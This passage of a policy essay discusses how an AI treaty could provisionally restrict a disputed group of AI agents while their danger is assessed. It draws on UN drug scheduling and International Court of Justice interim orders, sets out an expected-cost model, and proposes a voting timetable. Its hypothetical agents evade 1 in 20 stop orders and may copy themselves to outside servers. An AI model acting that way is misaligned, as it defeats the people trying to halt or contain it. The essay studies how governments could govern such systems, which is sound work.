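If the agents are covered until cleared, the developer has a strong reason to hand over its logs quickly. MIRI's draft comes close to this rule by presuming that unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence. A party that discovers such a run must also halt it, and under the draft by Scher and colleagues the run may resume only if the technical body approves. However, this rule makes objecting an easy way to stop a competitor. The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring the objecting state to submit evidence before the restriction begins.

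Under the opposite rule, developers know which requirements apply to them, and nobody can stop a harmless product on suspicion alone. But governments can prolong a dispute just by objecting, as those defending asbestos exports have done for twenty years.

Temporary coverage limits the damage either side can do by stalling. The objecting state has to make its case before the deadline, and the home state can't delay indefinitely, though it may try to use up the time by withholding records. Officials tend to use the time they have. American law lets the Drug Enforcement Administration control a new drug that poses an imminent hazard for up to two years, plus a one-year extension. The agency used this power on ten synthetic stimulants on 7 March 2014, according to UNODC's *DEA places 10 synthetic cathinones under temporary control* (2014). It made the controls permanent in March 2017, just before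 the third year ran out.

Notification burdens the developer least, and it lets other governments prepare their defences and plan tests. It is probably enough for a system whose dangers would build up slowly, but it would not stop one whose dangers developed quickly. A developer that has filed its notice can also tell critics that it has complied with the treaty.

### Provisional control of drugs

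The two UN drug conventions allow provisional control of a substance while scientists assess it, but only one lets an international body impose that control. Provisional control is meant to keep trafficking or abuse from getting worse during the assessment, according to UNODC's *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020).

Under Article 3 of the 1961 convention (United Nations, 1964), once the Commission on Narcotic Drugs has notice of a substance that isn't in Schedule I or II, it may require every party to apply the Schedule I controls until it makes its final decision. It doesn't need a finding from the WHO first.

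The article sets no expiry date for these controls, so they could apparently continue indefinitely if the Commission never reached a final decision. The provisional measure would then have become "covered until cleared". This is a realistic worry, because the expert committee that assesses drugs for the WHO once went six years without its regular meetings for lack of money (Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, 2014, *Scheduling in the international drug control system*).

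Article 2 of the United Nations' *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) is much weaker. If a notification indicates that a drug is suitable for one of the two strictest schedules, the parties must "examine" the possibility of provisional control. Each government then decides whether to impose such control.

Britain asked for provisional control of mephedrone, a stimulant that dealers had sold as a "legal high", under this procedure in January 2014. Hallam and colleagues describe this as the first use of the conventions' provisional controls. The Secretary-General had sent all member states a note about the proposal by 7 February, according to a US government notice. In March an American delegate said that 40 countries had already introduced domestic controls, but that formal international control would have to wait until the next year's session or later (CND Blog's *CND Plenary Day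 3* (2014)).

India, where producers were reportedly making mephedrone, did not control it until February 2015, its delegate told the Commission the following month (CND Blog's *CND Day 1 Agenda item 6b change in the scope of control* (2015)). At that session, about fourteen months after Britain's request, the Commission placed the drug under international control (UK government's *UK secures UN ban on ‘legal high’ mephedrone* (2015)), but the convention's 180-day delay still had to pass. In the meantime, a manufacturer could have operated legally in any country that had chosen not to act.

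Hallam and colleagues object that provisional control restricts a drug before scientists have examined it, which can do harm if the drug is useful. Ketamine, which some governments wanted to control, is often the only anaesthetic available in poor countries. The WHO's experts recommended against international control in 2006, and repeated the advice in 2012 after hearing that controls would limit access to emergency surgery. Restricting something safe can therefore lead to deaths as well as lost profits, and so could restricting AI agents that hospitals had come to rely on.

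### Interim orders from the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice can order provisional measures to protect the rights in dispute until it decides a case, without first finding that anyone has broken a treaty. The judges must find that the court appears to have jurisdiction, that the rights claimed are at least plausible, and that the measures would protect those rights. They must also find a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment.

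If the AI treaty sends disputes to the Court, the objecting state could probably meet most of these conditions. "An AI system" plausibly includes a group of agents, and an order to keep the group switched off would clearly protect the state's right to have others comply. The condition on imminent harm would be harder to meet. The Court rejected Argentina's request partly because the mills would not start operating for at least another year. It might similarly refuse to stop agents that evade 1 in 20 stop orders if nobody could show that these particular agents could cause a catastrophe soon.

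The Court can act quickly when it has to. In March 1999 Germany asked it to prevent the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German national, in Arizona. The judges issued an order the next day, but Arizona executed him anyway. In 2001 the Court held that such orders are legally binding, a point lawyers had long disputed.

A state might disobey even a binding order. In 1973 the Court told France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia while Australia's case was pending. France, which had refused to take part in the case, carried out more tests that summer. An order also binds only the states in the lawsuit, whereas provisional control under the 1961 drug convention applies to every party. If several countries could build a dangerous kind of AI, an order against one would leave the others free to continue.

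### When temporary coverage costs less

A simple model helps to show when a treaty should restrict a disputed system. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *c* the monthly cost of restricting a safe system, and *h* the expected monthly harm from leaving a dangerous one unrestricted. Restricting the system is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected monthly cost of restriction is (1 − *p*) × *c*. Leaving it alone is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the expected monthly cost of that is *p* × *h*. Temporary coverage is cheaper when

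*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

If *c* is 1 and *h* is 99, the cut-off is 1%, so the treaty should cover the agents even if they are very probably safe. If *h* is only 9, the cut-off rises to 10%. If evaluators put *p* at 5%, the expected loss from restricting the agents is 0.95 a month in either case. The expected loss from leaving them unrestricted is 4.95 a month if *h* is 99, so the treaty should restrict them. If *h* is 9, that loss is only 0.45 a month, so the treaty should leave them unrestricted.

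A longer dispute increases the expected harm from both choices in the same proportion, so the cut-off stays the same, but a wrong choice does more harm. With *p* at 5% and *h* at 99, the expected harm from leaving the agents alone is 4 units greater than from restricting them if the dispute lasts one month, and 120 units greater if it lasts thirty.

Weaker evidence can justify a milder restriction. Suppose that freezing the number of agents and admitting inspectors is a tenth as burdensome as shutting the group down, but prevents a third of the harm. With *h* at 99, the cut-off for these steps is 0.1 / (0.1 + 33), or about 0.3%. The treaty could therefore start with inspection and reserve a shutdown for cases with stronger evidence.

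The model has serious limits when some of the harm is irreversible. It adds up monthly losses as if later months could make up for a bad one, but a good decision in the tenth month can't undo a catastrophe in the second. A government that takes this seriously will want a lower cut-off than the formula gives. Restriction can also cause irreversible harm, such as when a patient goes without surgery or a company goes bankrupt.

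The larger problem is that the governments won't agree on *p*. If the cut-off is 1%, and the home state puts the probability at 0.5% while the objecting state puts it at 20%, each can use the same formula to support its own position. But if the home state's own estimate is 3%, the disagreement doesn't matter, and the home state should accept temporary coverage even though it thinks the objecting state is exaggerating. It may refuse anyway, because its developer bears most of *c* while the whole world shares *h*.

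### How far AI could move during a dispute

The Court took about thirty months to give its opinion on the right to strike, although the ILO had asked it to answer "urgently". Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every four months. If that rate held for thirty months, task length would grow about 180-fold. Developers whose best systems could do one-hour tasks when the question reached the Court would have systems that could do tasks of more than four weeks' full-time work by the time it answered.

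At the same rate, the fourteen months that mephedrone took would allow 3.5 doublings, an increase of about 11-fold. Thirty days, the length of an emergency change under MIRI's draft, would allow about a quarter of a doubling, which would lengthen a one-hour task to about 71 minutes.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The result depends heavily on the doubling time: over thirty months, capability would grow about 1,000-fold if it doubled every three months, but 32-fold if it doubled every six. A system that can work 180 times longer also does not pose 180 times the danger. The disputed agents might not improve at all, because they run on a finished model. But the developer would probably have replaced them several times, and a ruling on them would help only if the treaty also applied it to successors of the same kind.

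### The agent group in one procedure

No single body examined so far is fast, expert, representative and legally authoritative. A treaty could combine several of them, with each acting at the stage that suits it. For the several hundred agents, the timetable might be as follows:

1. **Day 7.** After the objecting state submits evidence, the secretariat covers the agents for 90 days. The developer may keep running them but may not add more, and it must preserve its logs and admit testers.
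2. **Day 60.** The scientific panel reports how often the group evades stop orders and whether it can copy itself to outside servers.
3. **Day 90.** The parties vote, in writing if necessary, on whether to confirm the coverage. Confirmation needs 45 of the 60.
4. **Afterwards.** Any party may have the International Court of Justice review what "an AI system" means.

While a case moves from the secretariat to the panel, the main risk is that the testers will have nothing to test. The developer might deny them access to the full group, or shut it down on day 20 and start a slightly different one on day 21. The treaty should pause the 90-day clock while the developer withholds access, and extend coverage to any replacement that works the same way. It should require the secretariat to have new evidence before covering the same agents again. Otherwise the secretariat could keep renewing its decision,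 as the Director-General could under MIRI's draft. The secretariat should also have to ask the panel to test both the single agent and the group.

The panel's report may arrive late or reach no clear result. If the parties had to vote without it, they would again choose according to their relations with the home state. Guaranteed funding and a team of testers on standby would help prevent another delay like the WHO committee's six-year gap. If the panel has a good reason to need more time, a single 30-day extension seems reasonable. The parties should also have to accept the panel's measurements, as the Commission on Narcotic Drugs must under the 1971 convention. Otherwise they would spend the remaining month arguing about the tests.

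The procedure is most likely to fail at the vote. If 38 parties vote to confirm coverage, 9 vote against and 13 don't vote, confirmation falls 7 votes short of the required 45, although most parties supported it. If a failed vote ends the coverage, the home state needs only 15 other governments to vote no or stay away. If the coverage continues until 45 parties vote to end it, the objecting state and 15 other governments could keep a harmless system restricted for years.

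The treaty also has to specify what happens if no vote takes place. In 2007 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs decided by consensus not to vote on a WHO recommendation to relax controls on dronabinol, a medicine related to cannabis, and the stricter controls stayed in place. Hallam and colleagues point out that a party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review a scheduling decision, but can't ask it to review a decision not to vote.

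One solution is to let the panel's finding decide what happens in a deadlock. If the annex set a limit of 1 evasion in 1,000 trials and the panel found that the group evaded in 1 of 20, coverage would continue for another six months and the parties would vote again. If the group was within the limit, coverage would lapse and only a duty to notify would remain. The parties would have chosen the limit themselves and could still end coverage with 45 votes, though governments might complain that this gives scientists too much power.

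A second deadlock should end the coverage, whatever the panel found. Otherwise a temporary decision by officials would become permanent without the approval the treaty requires. Ending coverage could release a dangerous system, and the objecting state's remaining legal option would be to sue and ask for an interim order. If the home state had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction, the objecting state could not do that either, and the two governments would again be interpreting the treaty for themselves.

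If the parties confirm the coverage, the home state will probably ask for legal review. The coverage should stay in effect during the review, as decisions generally do under both drug conventions. If a request suspended the coverage, every home state would make one, and would benefit more from a long delay than from winning the case.

The Court could still take thirty months and then decide that "an AI system" never included groups, in which case the developer would have lost business needlessly all that time. The parties could agree in advance to compensate it from a common fund, which would also give governments a reason to be careful about voting for coverage. The parties should also make clear whether they are voting on these agents alone or interpreting the treaty for every similar group.
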